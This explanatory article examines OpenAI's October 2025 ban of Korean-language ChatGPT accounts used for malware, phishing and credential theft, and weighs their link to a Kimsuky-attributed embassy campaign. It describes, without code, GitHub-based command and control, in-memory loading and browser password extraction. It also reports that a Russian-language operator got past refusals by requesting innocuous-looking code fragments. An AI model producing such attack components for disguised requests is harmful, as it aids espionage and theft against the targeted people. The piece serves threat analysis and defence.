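# The Korean-language ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for malware development (October 2025)

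## What did OpenAI report in October 2025?

On 7 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Korean. The operators had wanted help with malware, systems for controlling infected computers, phishing and password theft. The case takes up three pages of OpenAI's 37-page threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's evidence overlapped with a campaign against embassies in Seoul that the security firm Trellix had tied to North Korea, but OpenAI could not independently determine who ran the accounts or for whom. It also found no evidence that its models gave the operators capabilities beyond what was already publicly available.

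### How an attack of this kind works

OpenAI's case study leans on the embassy campaign, which is also a convenient way into the vocabulary. In Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*, the firm's researchers counted at least 19 spear-phishing emails between March and July 2025. Spear phishing means deceptive messages written for particular people or offices, as opposed to scam mail sent to everyone. Around 19 May, for instance, several embassies in Seoul received what looked like an invitation from the US embassy to an Independence Day celebration. The email linked to an encrypted ZIP archive, which antivirus software has trouble reading, and supplied the password. Inside was a Windows shortcut with a PDF icon. Security people call the whole pretence, message and fake document together, a lure. (OpenAI describes the targets as "South Korean diplomatic missions", which sounds like South Korea's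 own embassies. Trellix describes attacks on other countries' missions in Seoul, and on a few foreign ministries.)

Opening the shortcut started a hidden script that sent out what it found and received instructions through a channel known as command and control, or C2. Attackers have traditionally run their own C2 servers, which defenders can find and block. The embassy attackers instead used private repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The script uploaded a description of the victim's computer to a repository, then read a small text file there that held the address of the next piece of malware. The attackers could change what every infected machine downloaded by editing that one file, and the traffic looked like a developer's normal use of GitHub to a network monitor.

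The malware at the end of the chain was a variant of XenoRAT, an open-source remote access trojan (RAT). A RAT lets an attacker operate a victim's computer from a distance. This variant could record keystrokes, take screenshots, switch on the webcam and microphone, and copy files.

An attack like this leaves technical traces, which investigators call indicators. Trellix published a long list of them: file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), server addresses, download links, and the email accounts that sent the lures. If another company finds one of those addresses in its own records, it has reason to suspect a connection. A shared private server is stronger evidence than a shared technique, which two groups can easily have in common. The kind of overlap matters here because OpenAI reported overlapping indicators but made no attribution.

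### Kimsuky

The group that Trellix named, Kimsuky, is a North Korean espionage group active since at least 2012. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), a joint advisory by US and South Korean agencies, places it under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main military intelligence organisation. Kimsuky's primary job, according to the advisory, is to supply the regime with stolen data and geopolitical insight. Much of that comes from people who study North Korea for a living. A Kimsuky operator may pose as a journalist or a professor and send a harmless email to start a conversation. The target's reply is sometimes useful intelligence in itself, and the operator may then send a malicious attachment.

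Security companies use different names for the same hacking groups, so Kimsuky is also called APT43, Emerald Sleet, Thallium and Velvet Chollima. MITRE ATT&CK's *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, warns that definitions of North Korean groups overlap significantly and that some researchers use the name Lazarus Group for all of the state's hacking. The entry also records that Kimsuky has stolen and laundered cryptocurrency to fund its own operations, so a financial motive does not rule the group out. OpenAI's October case study does not name Kimsuky.

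### OpenAI's earlier North Korean cases

OpenAI had named the group before, in its first public threat disclosure on 14 February 2024. That disclosure, made jointly with Microsoft, covered five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The North Korean one was Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes as overlapping with Kimsuky. Its operators had used language models to find think tanks and experts who work on North Korea, and to draft text probably meant for spear-phishing emails. They also asked for help with basic scripts and with publicly known software flaws, including "Follina" in a Microsoft support tool. OpenAI's half of the disclosure, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), reported that the company had terminated the accounts.

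OpenAI could name these groups confidently in 2024 because Microsoft was already tracking their infrastructure. Microsoft saw activity coming from it and passed that information to OpenAI, along with the groups' identities.

A year later OpenAI used looser language. *Cyber threat actors* (2025), a case from its February 2025 report, described accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean groups. Some behaved in ways consistent with Kimsuky, and others were possibly connected to an actor that a source OpenAI considered credible had linked to APT38, a North Korean group best known for stealing money. OpenAI found the accounts through a tip from an unnamed industry partner. The operators asked for help with open-source remote administration tools, code for guessing passwords on Windows' remote login service, and phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. While debugging a way to make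 programs start automatically on a Mac, one of them inadvertently revealed web addresses that hosted malware unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors now detect the files. This is the only one of OpenAI's North Korean cases in which the chat logs visibly produced something outsiders could use.

Like the earlier cluster, the October accounts involved cryptocurrency phishing and Mac development. OpenAI does not connect the two clusters, and neither interest is distinctive enough to link them.

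The other strand concerns fake job applicants. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In February 2025 OpenAI banned dozens of accounts that seemed to be part of such a scheme, and it banned more in June. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) distinguishes core operators, who tried to automate résumé writing, from likely contractors, who filled in applications. Some clues suggested that there were operators in Africa, and the core group was recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. OpenAI could not determine anyone's location or nationality, and wrote only that the behaviour was consistent with known North Korean schemes, using much the same wording as it later did in October.

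### The October report

Between that first disclosure and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks. It uses "network" broadly, and the October edition also covers scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar, propaganda operations from Russia and China, and users with apparent ties to Chinese government bodies who wanted help with proposals for surveillance tools. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the web page that introduced the report, that the trend was for threat actors to "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

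Three of the case studies deal with hacking, and OpenAI disclosed little about the Korean one compared with the other two. In the Russian-language case, an operator used several accounts to work on a RAT, tools for stealing credentials and ways to avoid detection. OpenAI connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. The Chinese-language case involved phishing and malware development, and it overlapped with activity that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one email address was used both to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages.

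In each of those cases, OpenAI gave at least one specific link between the accounts and activity outside ChatGPT. For the Korean-language accounts, it wrote that indicators from its casework overlapped with the Trellix report, but did not specify which ones. It also mentioned the language, the hours of activity and the general themes, which are weaker evidence than a shared address. The Korean case is also the shortest of the three and the only one without a table that sorts the requests by attack technique.

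The report is best dated to 7 October 2025, the date on its web page. A standalone version of the case study, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), is dated 1 October, although its first line cites the October report as the original place of publication. The earlier date is almost certainly a placeholder, because case pages from the June and February reports are also dated the first of the month. The June report's page, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is dated 5 June, while its job-applicant case is dated 1 June. The February report's page, which has the same title, is dated 21 February, and its case page is dated 1 February.

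### How OpenAI investigates

Most of these operators' requests would have looked ordinary coming from someone else, since programmers routinely convert browser extensions, debug scripts and set up private networks. OpenAI calls such requests the "gray zone". A filter that judges one message at a time can do little to identify misuse here, because a hacker and a student may send the same message. OpenAI says it instead looks at patterns of behaviour across many interactions.

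OpenAI reported that many of the Korean-language accounts were active within the same narrow windows of time. Each tended to stick to one job, such as building extensions for the Mac's file browser or configuring Windows servers, whereas an ordinary developer would probably bring every problem to the same account. This looks like a team dividing up its work, though a small software firm in Seoul might leave a similar trace. A criminal team is the more likely explanation because other requests asked for scripts to extract saved browser passwords and drafts of phishing emails, and because the activity overlapped with Trellix's findings.

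Less is public about how OpenAI's investigations begin. In 2024 the company wrote that its teams use its own models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries interact with the platform and assess their broader intentions. Outside tips started the Emerald Sleet case and the February 2025 hacking case. OpenAI has not disclosed what first drew its attention to the October accounts, so it is unclear whether it found them independently and then noticed the resemblance to Trellix's findings, or used Trellix's list to search for them. The resemblance would be somewhat better evidence if OpenAI had found the accounts independently.

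OpenAI's full February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), argues that an AI company is well placed to do this work. Email providers and social networks each see one part of an operation, while an AI company may see the same people debug their code and write the messages that go with it. But once an operator copies a script out of ChatGPT, OpenAI generally cannot tell whether anyone ran it.

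OpenAI disabled all the accounts associated with the operation and shared indicators with unnamed partners. The sharing may well matter more than the bans. Scam centres described in the same report often tried to start again after OpenAI banned them, and nothing obvious would stop a hacking team from doing the same. But a partner with the indicators can look for the same people on its own systems.

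### What the case study leaves out

OpenAI did not say how many accounts it banned, when it banned them or when they were in use. It did not identify the models involved or name any victims. It described what the operators asked for and received but published no transcripts, and it kept the indicators private.

Some of this reticence is easy to defend. Publishing the indicators could show the operators what gave them away, and transcripts of working attack code would help other attackers. It is harder to see how a rough count of the accounts would have done harm. In February 2025 OpenAI at least called the North Korean hacking accounts it reported a "small cluster", and it put the job-applicant accounts in the dozens. "Cluster" alone could mean six accounts or sixty, and the number affects how to read "many accounts active in narrow time windows".

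The missing dates are a more serious gap. Nimmo and colleagues described the report's cases as coming from "the past quarter". If they meant this strictly, the disruption happened between July and early October 2025. It is not known when the operators began using ChatGPT. Trellix's data run to 28 July, so the accounts may have been active during the embassy campaign or only after the period Trellix studied.

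Without these details, journalists had to decide for themselves how confidently to attribute the accounts. Derek B. Johnson's CyberScoop article on the report, *OpenAI*, called them "likely tied to North Korea" but noted that OpenAI had made no formal attribution. None of the case studies in OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), covers the Korean-language accounts. They deal with romance scams and other fraud, the targeting of individuals online, and covert influence operations.

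## What did the accounts ask ChatGPT to do?

OpenAI summarizes the requests in a few examples and a list of five groups. The requests range from ways of hiding malware in memory to a sample privacy policy, and a small software company could have made many of those on the list.

### One account, one job

OpenAI says some accounts each focused on a single task, such as working on extensions for Finder (the Mac's file browser), converting Chrome extensions to Safari for Apple's App Store, or setting up virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels between computers, on Windows Server. Employees can use a VPN to reach an office network from home, and intruders can use one to appear to connect from the server's location.

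CyberScoop called this a "modular, factory-like approach". The Russian-language operator in the same report instead used a few accounts and returned to the same code over many conversations.

The pattern could come from a team, or from one careful person who kept each project separate so that no single chat history revealed all the work. Either way, anyone who looked at one account would probably see a developer with an ordinary problem, as in all three of OpenAI's examples. OpenAI does not say whether the requests for password-stealing scripts and phishing emails came from separate accounts or from the same ones as the Finder work. It would help to know, because an account with questions about both Safari extensions and other people's cookies is much easier to judge than two accounts with questions about only one of them.

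### The five groups of requests

OpenAI labels the malware requests "implant and RAT-adjacent development". An implant is malware that stays on a victim's computer, and "adjacent" suggests that the operators were asking about parts of a RAT rather than a finished one. One part was reflective DLL loading. A DLL is a file of code that Windows programs can share. Normally Windows loads it from disk, where antivirus software can inspect it. In reflective loading, a program puts the code in memory and runs it without a file on disk. MITRE's *Reflective Code Loading* uses the absence of that file to define the technique. Legitimate programs sometimes do this too, for example to run a plug-in they have just decrypted. MITRE notes that defenders cannot easily prevent the technique because it relies on system features.

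The operators also asked about API hooking, which means intercepting the calls a program makes to Windows. Antivirus products and debugging tools use hooks to see what other programs are doing. Malware can use them to copy passwords as they are sent to a program, or to hide its own files from folder listings. OpenAI describes all this work as "exploration", which may mean little more than asking how the techniques work.

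The credential requests are harder to explain as innocent. The operators used ChatGPT to write, change and debug scripts that extract saved passwords, cookies and encryption keys from Chrome and Edge. Websites use cookies to remember who has logged in, so a thief who copies one may be able to skip the login. On Windows, Chrome has relied on a built-in service called DPAPI to encrypt these secrets. Google (2024) explained that DPAPI protects them from other users of the same computer, but not from malicious software that runs as the logged-in user, because Windows gives that software the same access as the user. A password manager importing saved logins needs much the same access, as does an investigator examining a seized laptop.

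In July 2024 Google announced a further layer of encryption for Chrome, meant to tie the secrets to the application. OpenAI mentions code for decrypting data protected this way in its Russian-language case, but mentions only DPAPI in the Korean-language one. The Korean-language operators may have been using older methods, or OpenAI's shorter summary of their case may leave out the newer ones.

The phishing drafts were in Korean. Many concerned cryptocurrency and imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies, which regularly send genuine notices of this kind. The operators also worked on the web pages that such emails link to. They experimented with HTML obfuscation, which scrambles a page's code so that scanners struggle to read it but the page still displays normally. Legitimate companies also do this to make their code harder to copy.

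The accounts also asked for help with imitations of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, and with ways to relay the real test through another page. A familiar security check makes a fake login page more convincing, and it may also keep out automated tools that look for phishing sites. A developer might legitimately relay the real test to visitors whose network blocks Google, but an imitation has few honest uses outside security training.

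The requests for Mac Finder and Safari extensions look the most innocent. File-syncing services use Finder extensions to mark which files have finished uploading, and Safari extensions block adverts or fill in forms. An intruder could use the same access to watch folders or read a victim's webmail. Listing a malicious extension in the App Store would make it look trustworthy, and the sample privacy policy the operators requested would help with an application. But OpenAI does not say what the extensions were for or whether the operators submitted any to Apple. The work could even have been a paid programming job.

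OpenAI gives the least detail about the cryptocurrency requests. The operators asked for help with failing API calls (requests that one program sends to another) and with wallet interactions. A payment app has to check balances and send coins, but a thief would need the same functions to empty a stolen wallet. The case study doesn't indicate whose wallets these were or whether any money moved.

### Cloud storage and GitHub

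Separately from the five groups, OpenAI describes experiments with the file-sharing services pCloud, file.io and Google Drive. On Google Drive, the operators worked on direct links and on scripts that use the service automatically. Direct links are more convenient for scripts because they return the file itself, while ordinary sharing links usually open a preview page with a download button.

The accounts also asked about GitHub's raw content retrieval, which fetches a file from a repository without the web page around it, and about tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program log in without anyone typing a password. Companies use these functions for backups and software updates, but an intruder can use them to deliver malware, as the embassy attackers did. Many organisations cannot block Google or GitHub without disrupting their own work. OpenAI thinks the operators may have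 been setting up malware downloads of this kind while they used ChatGPT, though it found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs in Trellix's report.

### The same question from two people

OpenAI puts many of these requests in its gray zone, and an example helps explain why. Someone with a Chrome extension that reads the open web page and sends selected text to a server might ask ChatGPT how to make it work in Safari and what its App Store privacy policy should cover.

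If the person asking is an app developer, the extension might be a note-taking tool for saving passages from articles. ChatGPT would explain which functions Safari handles differently, how to package the extension as a Mac app and what the policy should disclose. A member of the cluster could ask the same question in the same words and get the same answer, because converting an extension that steals email from a victim's open inbox and sends it to a spy's server takes almost the same work.

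The spying use in this example is hypothetical, but Kimsuky has since used a browser extension in a similar way. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, published in August 2026, describes a malicious Chrome extension that automatically copied victims' Gmail data. Its code was full of Korean comments, debugging messages and emoji, which the security firm took as signs of generative AI. No public evidence connects the extension to the accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

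Refusing every question about extensions would make a model useless to legitimate developers but barely hinder spies, who could read Apple's documentation instead. OpenAI says its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the hacking cases it reported. The Russian-language operator got around refusals by asking for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembling them elsewhere. OpenAI mentions no refusals in the Korean case study, and it lists scripts for extracting saved passwords among the outputs. The operators may have given an innocent reason for wanting these scripts, or the model may have treated them as ordinary security work.

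### The embassy campaign, stage by stage

Trellix could describe the embassy campaign in far more detail, because its researchers had the emails, the malware and logs from the attackers' GitHub repositories. The earliest known email went to a Central European embassy on 6 March 2025 and offered a gas safety inspection. Trellix thinks it was probably a test. Later that month the attackers sent invitations to a United Nations Command lunch and supposed minutes of a meeting of EU political counsellors. The campaign peaked in May, with the US embassy invitation and an interview request from a fictitious diplomatic journal. On 28 July the attackers sent an "urgent letter" posing as the Polish ambassador. They sent several of the emails between 6 and 9 a.m. Korean time, so that they would be waiting when staff got to work.

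The password-protected archives came through Dropbox, Google Drive or the Korean service Daum, whose links often expired soon after use. Trellix found at least 54 decoy PDFs, in languages including Korean, English, Persian, Arabic, French and Russian. The PDFs contained no malicious code. They made the deception convincing while the disguised shortcut carried out the attack.

The hidden script scheduled itself to run again. It recorded the computer's Windows version, running programs and network address, uploaded them to GitHub with a token stored in the malware, and then deleted its local copies. The attackers had at least two GitHub accounts with 15 private repositories between them, each devoted to a theme or set of targets.

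The final malware was stored on Dropbox. From the logs, the attackers appear to have sometimes changed the files there several times within an hour, both to deliver malware and to remove the traces afterwards. The download had the file extension of a text document and its first few bytes were wrong, so it did not look like a compressed program. The script corrected those bytes, unpacked the XenoRAT variant and loaded it straight into memory, without ever saving it as an executable file on the victim's disk.

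### How closely the two match

| | ChatGPT accounts | Embassy campaign | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Fetching raw files and handling tokens | Scripts fetched instructions and used a token to upload data | Yes |
| Cloud-hosted files | pCloud, file.io and Google Drive | Dropbox, Google Drive and Daum | Yes, but only Google Drive appears in both |
| Running code in memory | Reflective DLL loading and in-memory execution | XenoRAT variant loaded in memory | Yes, in general terms |
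| Credentials | Scripts to extract passwords and cookies from browsers | Keystroke logging | Partly |
| Lures | Often cryptocurrency, government or finance | Mostly diplomatic | No |
| Mac software | Finder and Safari extensions | None; the attack ran on Windows | No |

Each of the first three matches would mean little by itself. Programmers fetch files from GitHub every day, for example. The three mean more together, because an attacker would need all of them to build the later part of the embassy attack. The in-memory match is loose, however. The embassy attackers loaded their RAT with a standard function of .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, whereas reflective DLL loading usually means writing a substitute for Windows' own loader. OpenAI's description is too general to show whether the operators also asked about the .NET method.

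The lures differ more clearly. Trellix mentions none about cryptocurrency. Some of those it found had nothing to do with diplomacy, including an application form for an international school in Seoul and a hospital check-up form, but these would suit diplomats living in the city. Trellix also tracked a web address that imitated Naver, the Korean internet portal, but did not see the attackers use it for phishing.

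More recent attacks make this difference less significant. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Fortinet had found hackers, probably linked to North Korea, using disguised shortcuts and GitHub against South Korean organisations. In August, the South Korean security company Genians described Kimsuky attacks in which scripts used GitHub tokens and named files of stolen data in the same style as in the embassy campaign. The attackers installed a different RAT, AsyncRAT, and some of their lures were about cryptocurrency and investments.

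A follow-up report, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, examined 13 malicious shortcuts collected between 11 and 19 August 2026. The file names referred to topics such as insurance premiums, interest payments and card payments. Genians concluded that Kimsuky had expanded from diplomatic, security and academic themes into finance and business while still using its GitHub method. So one group can use both kinds of lure with much the same tools, but attacks in 2026 cannot show what the ChatGPT accounts were for in 2025.

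The attacks that Genians described also start with Windows shortcuts, so they don't explain the Mac requests. The October requests most closely resemble those in OpenAI's February 2025 case, which involved the same interest in Macs and cryptocurrency and also included requests for scripts to run code from memory and obfuscate HTML. They have less in common with the embassy campaign.

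## Were the operators North Korean?

The operators were probably North Korean, but the public evidence falls well short of proof. The case depends on linking the ChatGPT accounts to the embassy campaign, and that campaign to Kimsuky. The first link rests on OpenAI's evidence, most of which is private. Trellix published much more about the second, including some signs of a connection to China that complicate the attribution.

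### From the ChatGPT accounts to the embassy campaign

OpenAI says that the overlap with Trellix's findings fits what security researchers know of North Korean hackers. It says the overlap includes the use of Korean, activity consistent with the UTC+8 (China) and UTC+9 (both Koreas and Japan) time zones, and operational themes. But OpenAI says it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

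Because OpenAI wrote "including", outsiders can't tell whether it found a shared address or account name in addition to weaker similarities, such as language and working hours, or relied mostly on the weaker ones. A shared technical trace seems more likely, because the company also passed "relevant indicators" to partners, who could do little with a language and some working hours.

The operators' use of Korean excludes most of the world's hackers, but it doesn't show whether they were from the North or the South. South Korea has about twice as many people as the North and far more internet users. South Korean thieves and security testers write Korean, as do many ethnic Koreans in north-eastern China. Spelling might help show where the operators came from, since the two Koreas have different standards, and Genians found North Korean spellings in attackers' logs in 2026. OpenAI does not say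 whether the banned users' Korean had North Korean features.

Either time zone alone is weak evidence that the operators were North Korean, because most Korean speakers live in one of the two. The combination is more suggestive, since a software firm in Seoul has no obvious reason to show up in UTC+8, and Trellix found both zones in the embassy attackers' activity. But OpenAI does not say how much activity fell in each zone or how it inferred the zones. If it had only the hours of activity, it may have listed both zones because it could not tell them apart, since a nine-to-six workday in Seoul covers the same hours as an eight-to-five workday in Beijing.

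The shared themes are even weaker evidence, given the mismatched lures and the Mac requests. Some accounts also asked about VPNs on Windows Server, and the embassy attackers ran XenoRAT's control program on a Windows Server 2022 machine, but so many businesses use Windows Server that this resemblance hardly counts.

A Korean-speaking criminal gang would fit all of these published signs about as well as Kimsuky would. Such a gang would have a motive to write phishing emails about cryptocurrency, and it could easily be in UTC+8, since phone-scam gangs that target South Koreans have long operated from China and the Philippines. If OpenAI has evidence that rules out such a gang, that evidence is among the indicators the company kept private.

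### Why the block on North Korea settles little

After its caveat, OpenAI adds that it blocks access from North Korea. Such a block depends on where a visitor's internet address appears to be, and a VPN or a rented server abroad changes that. The embassy attackers had rented servers in Seoul. If they had opened ChatGPT from one of them, they would have appeared to OpenAI to be in South Korea.

OpenAI's reports mention VPNs in other cases. The October edition describes a banned user who was "possibly using a VPN" to reach ChatGPT from China. The June 2025 case study on fake job applicants describes operators who researched VPNs and other remote-access tools that could bypass corporate security.

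North Korean hackers also don't need to be in North Korea. US officials have said that the country's cyber units often work from places such as China and Russia, according to The Record's *North Korea-linked hackers target embassies in Seoul in new espionage campaign*. So the block is no reason to doubt that the operators were North Korean. Because of the block, OpenAI would not expect to see a North Korean address in its records, even if someone in Pyongyang was using an account.

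### The Chinese-language case for comparison

OpenAI had a firmer connection in the Chinese-language case, where the same email address was used for a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, for phishing messages. Unrelated people rarely share an email address, though they may speak the same language and use GitHub.

OpenAI also found that details of the operators' code overlapped with published descriptions of GOVERSHELL, malware that Volexity had tied to UTA0388. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reported that Volexity had separately found strong evidence that the group used language models. The two companies therefore reached much the same conclusion from different material. Even so, OpenAI wrote only that the operators showed "hallmarks consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence.

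An equally strong connection was possible in the Korean-language case. Trellix published seven email addresses that had sent lures, including one that posed as the US embassy's protocol office. If one of those addresses had also registered a banned ChatGPT account, that would nearly settle the link between the account and the people who sent the lures. OpenAI mentions no such match. A shared server address would also help, but the dates of use would matter because hosting companies rent the same address to successive customers.

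### From the embassy campaign to Kimsuky

Trellix's best evidence is two server addresses. The embassy attackers sent emails from a rented server in Seoul whose address also appeared in their logs, and Trellix says this address belonged to known Kimsuky infrastructure. The other address hosted a C2 server for XenoRAT, and what Trellix calls "trusted sources" had linked it to APT43, another name for Kimsuky. The attackers also used an email account in the name of "The Morning Times", an alias that another unnamed source says appeared repeatedly in North Korea-linked phishing against people in the United States between February and September 2024.

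Readers cannot check who linked the second address to Kimsuky or why, so they have to trust Trellix's sources, which weakens this evidence.

The choice of targets is less informative. Embassies in Seoul would obviously interest a group that collects foreign-policy intelligence for North Korea, but they would presumably interest Chinese intelligence too.

Trellix also relied on the malware. The use of XenoRAT alone does not identify an attacker, because its source code has been on GitHub since around October 2023. But Trellix judged the embassy variant to be consistent with MoonPeak, a modified version of XenoRAT that Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, described in August 2024. MoonPeak's developers had renamed an internal component so that it worked only with their own servers and standard copies of XenoRAT could not connect to them. They disguised the code more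 heavily in later versions.

The delivery method also matches. Talos found a script that downloaded a file with a text document's extension, replaced its first six bytes and unpacked MoonPeak from it. The embassy attackers' script did almost exactly the same but replaced seven bytes.

### Kimsuky or another North Korean group?

Talos had high confidence that state-sponsored North Korean hackers were using the MoonPeak infrastructure. It was much less sure that they were Kimsuky. Their methods and server setup resembled Kimsuky's, but Talos had no "substantial technical evidence" of a connection, so it gave the hackers a provisional name, UAT-5394. According to Talos, UAT-5394 could be Kimsuky, or a team within it, that had switched to MoonPeak from another open-source RAT. It could also be a separate North Korean group that borrowed Kimsuky's methods.

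Later sources have not clearly resolved this. Malpedia's *UAT-5394*, an entry in a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists the group as a separate actor. The Japanese company IIJ saw new MoonPeak attacks on Korean users in January 2026, which again used disguised shortcuts and GitHub. OffSeq's *Malware MoonPeak Executed via LNK Files* (2026), a summary of IIJ's findings, attributes the malware only to "North Korean threat actors". Genians attributes a series of GitHub-based attacks to Kimsuky, with targets that included foreign diplomatic missions, but those attacks used AsyncRAT, not MoonPeak.

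MoonPeak is therefore better evidence that the operators were North Korean than that they belonged to Kimsuky. It isn't conclusive on either point. Talos found a ZIP file containing source code that matched early versions of the malware, so another group could conceivably have obtained a copy.

### Signs of China

Trellix then looked at when the attackers worked, and the results did not fully fit the other evidence. About 62% of their activity came from the UTC+8 time zone and 35.5% from UTC+9. They worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. They stopped for three days at the Qingming festival (4–6 April 2025) and for several days around China's Labour Day holiday (1–5 May). They did not pause as clearly for South Korean holidays. North Korean holidays matched the gaps only about a third of the time, though Trellix had low confidence in that comparison.

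The holiday evidence is weaker than it seems. 4 April 2025 was a Friday, so the three-day pause meant only one extra day off for people who already took weekends off. North Korea also observes that festival, under the name Chongmyong. In May, the 1st is a holiday in North Korea too, and the 3rd and 4th were a weekend, so a Chinese office would have been closed and a North Korean one presumably open only on Friday 2 May and Monday 5 May. The phishing emails can't show whether the attackers paused for the holidays, because Trellix lists none between 26 March and 24 April, or between 24 April and 13 May. Only the attackers' activity on GitHub could show this.

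The time-zone figures are harder to dismiss. They probably come from the GitHub repositories, because Git, the software they run on, records the computer's time-zone setting with each change. A user can alter that setting, but a Chinese group that wanted to pose as Kimsuky would have chosen Korean time.

Trellix offered three explanations: North Koreans working from China, a Chinese group imitating Kimsuky, or cooperation in which Chinese resources served North Korean aims. It attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, with North Korea as the sponsor, but gave no confidence level for that attribution. It had medium confidence that the operators were working from China or were "culturally Chinese".

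The simplest of the three explanations is that the operators were North Koreans working from China. The practice is well documented, and it would explain the mix of time zones if some of the team's computers kept Korean time. Chinese imitators would have needed a private version of the malware and servers that investigators already associated with Kimsuky. Cooperation is harder to rule out, partly because it could mean anything from a hired contractor to a joint operation.

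### The "Kim" leak

A similar question came up in August 2025, when two pseudonymous hackers, Saber and cyb0rg, published data from the computer of someone attacking South Korean government networks. *APT Down* (2025), their article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, called this person "Kim" and identified them as a member of Kimsuky. According to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government but Was It Really North Korea* (2025), the 8.9-gigabyte leak started an intense debate about who was responsible.

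Much about Kim looked North Korean. The computer's regional setting was Korean, the browser used Korean time, and Kim worked from about nine to five Pyongyang time. The files included settings for a web domain from an earlier Kimsuky campaign. But Kim also used Google to translate Korean into Chinese, and took time off for China's Dragon Boat Festival (a weekend and a Monday). Saber and cyb0rg "cautiously" concluded that Kim was Chinese and served the aims of both China and North Korea.

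Security companies went through the same files and disagreed:

- S2W's *Detailed Analysis of Phrack’s APT Down* (2025) found a direct association with Kimsuky unlikely. Kim read Chinese websites without translation and used Baidu's cloud storage, which requires identity documents such as a Chinese national ID or a passport.
- AhnLab's *Larva-25010* (2025) describes someone who spoke Chinese and no Korean, but who had collaborated with Kimsuky.
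- DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) expresses high confidence in a North Korean operator, who was probably living in China or working with Chinese help.

S2W and AhnLab have the stronger case. DomainTools relied on Korean text in the files and on commands Kim used to extract text from Korean PDFs. But logs from South Korean systems would contain Korean whoever stole them, and someone who can't read Korean would also need to extract a document's text to put it through a translator.

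The leak has no known connection to the ChatGPT accounts. It is relevant because OpenAI cites the same kind of evidence as Kim's clock and working hours, which suggested that Kim was Korean but were probably misleading. Saber and cyb0rg also wondered whether Kim had laid a false trail by pointing web domains at addresses known from Kimsuky's operations. Anyone who owns a domain can do that without controlling the server at that address. Trellix's server evidence is harder to fake this way, because the embassy attackers sent email from one of the suspicious addresses and controlled malware from the other.

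The ChatGPT operators wrote mainly in Korean, although Chinese would have worked just as well. Someone like Kim would hardly have done that. So if the embassy attackers were culturally Chinese, the accounts probably belonged to somebody else, perhaps Korean-speaking colleagues or people with no part in the campaign. If the attackers were North Koreans living in China, the language, the time zones and the servers would all be consistent. This is the most plausible explanation, but it assumes that the ChatGPT accounts and the embassy campaign are connected.

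### How the press handled the caveat

Many people would have read about the case without seeing OpenAI's caveat. The Hacker News wrote that the cluster "originated from North Korea". Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Blocks Global Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks*, described hacking efforts "originating from Russia, North Korea, and China". By 10 October the claim had reached ThaiCERT, a Thai government cybersecurity agency, whose *OpenAI Suspends Accounts of Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers* (2025) said that one group "was traced to North Korea".

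Other outlets were more careful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) referred only to "Korean-language operators". CyberScoop went further, calling them "likely tied to North Korea", but it included the caveat and mentioned the block on access from the country. All these articles describe the same OpenAI report, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

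"Originated from North Korea" is a poor choice of words even if the operators were North Korean, because it suggests that they used the accounts from inside the country. OpenAI's report gives no evidence of that. If Trellix is right about the embassy campaign, and the same people were involved, they may well have been in China.

### What wording does the evidence support?

"Suspected North Korean operators" is a fair description if the writer explains where the suspicion comes from. "Kimsuky used ChatGPT" claims too much, because it depends on both links holding and on an answer to the question that Talos left open.

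If someone is, to use made-up numbers, 70% sure that the accounts belonged to the embassy attackers and 90% sure that those attackers worked for North Korea, they should be 63% sure that both are true. Their overall confidence that the operators were North Korean should be somewhat higher, because the operators could have been North Korean without taking part in the embassy campaign. The accounts resemble those in OpenAI's February 2025 case, which gives that possibility a little support.

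OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a campaign that Trellix attributes to Kimsuky, but OpenAI did not attribute the accounts to anyone.

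## How much did ChatGPT help?

ChatGPT probably saved the operators time on work they could have done without it. OpenAI found no sign that it did more, but the company could see only part of the work and has not published an estimate of the time saved. In 2026 several companies learned more about how North Korean hackers use AI, though not about these accounts.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI reported "no evidence that model access enabled novel capabilities beyond what is already publicly available". It also reported no evidence that its models generated the malicious binaries in the campaigns Trellix described.

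A binary is a compiled program, such as the XenoRAT variant at the end of the embassy attack. The earlier stages were uncompiled scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language. OpenAI's statement therefore doesn't settle whether ChatGPT helped with the scripts, or with pieces of source code that someone later compiled. There is no public evidence that it did, and XenoRAT was already open source, so the attackers had little need for a chatbot to write it.

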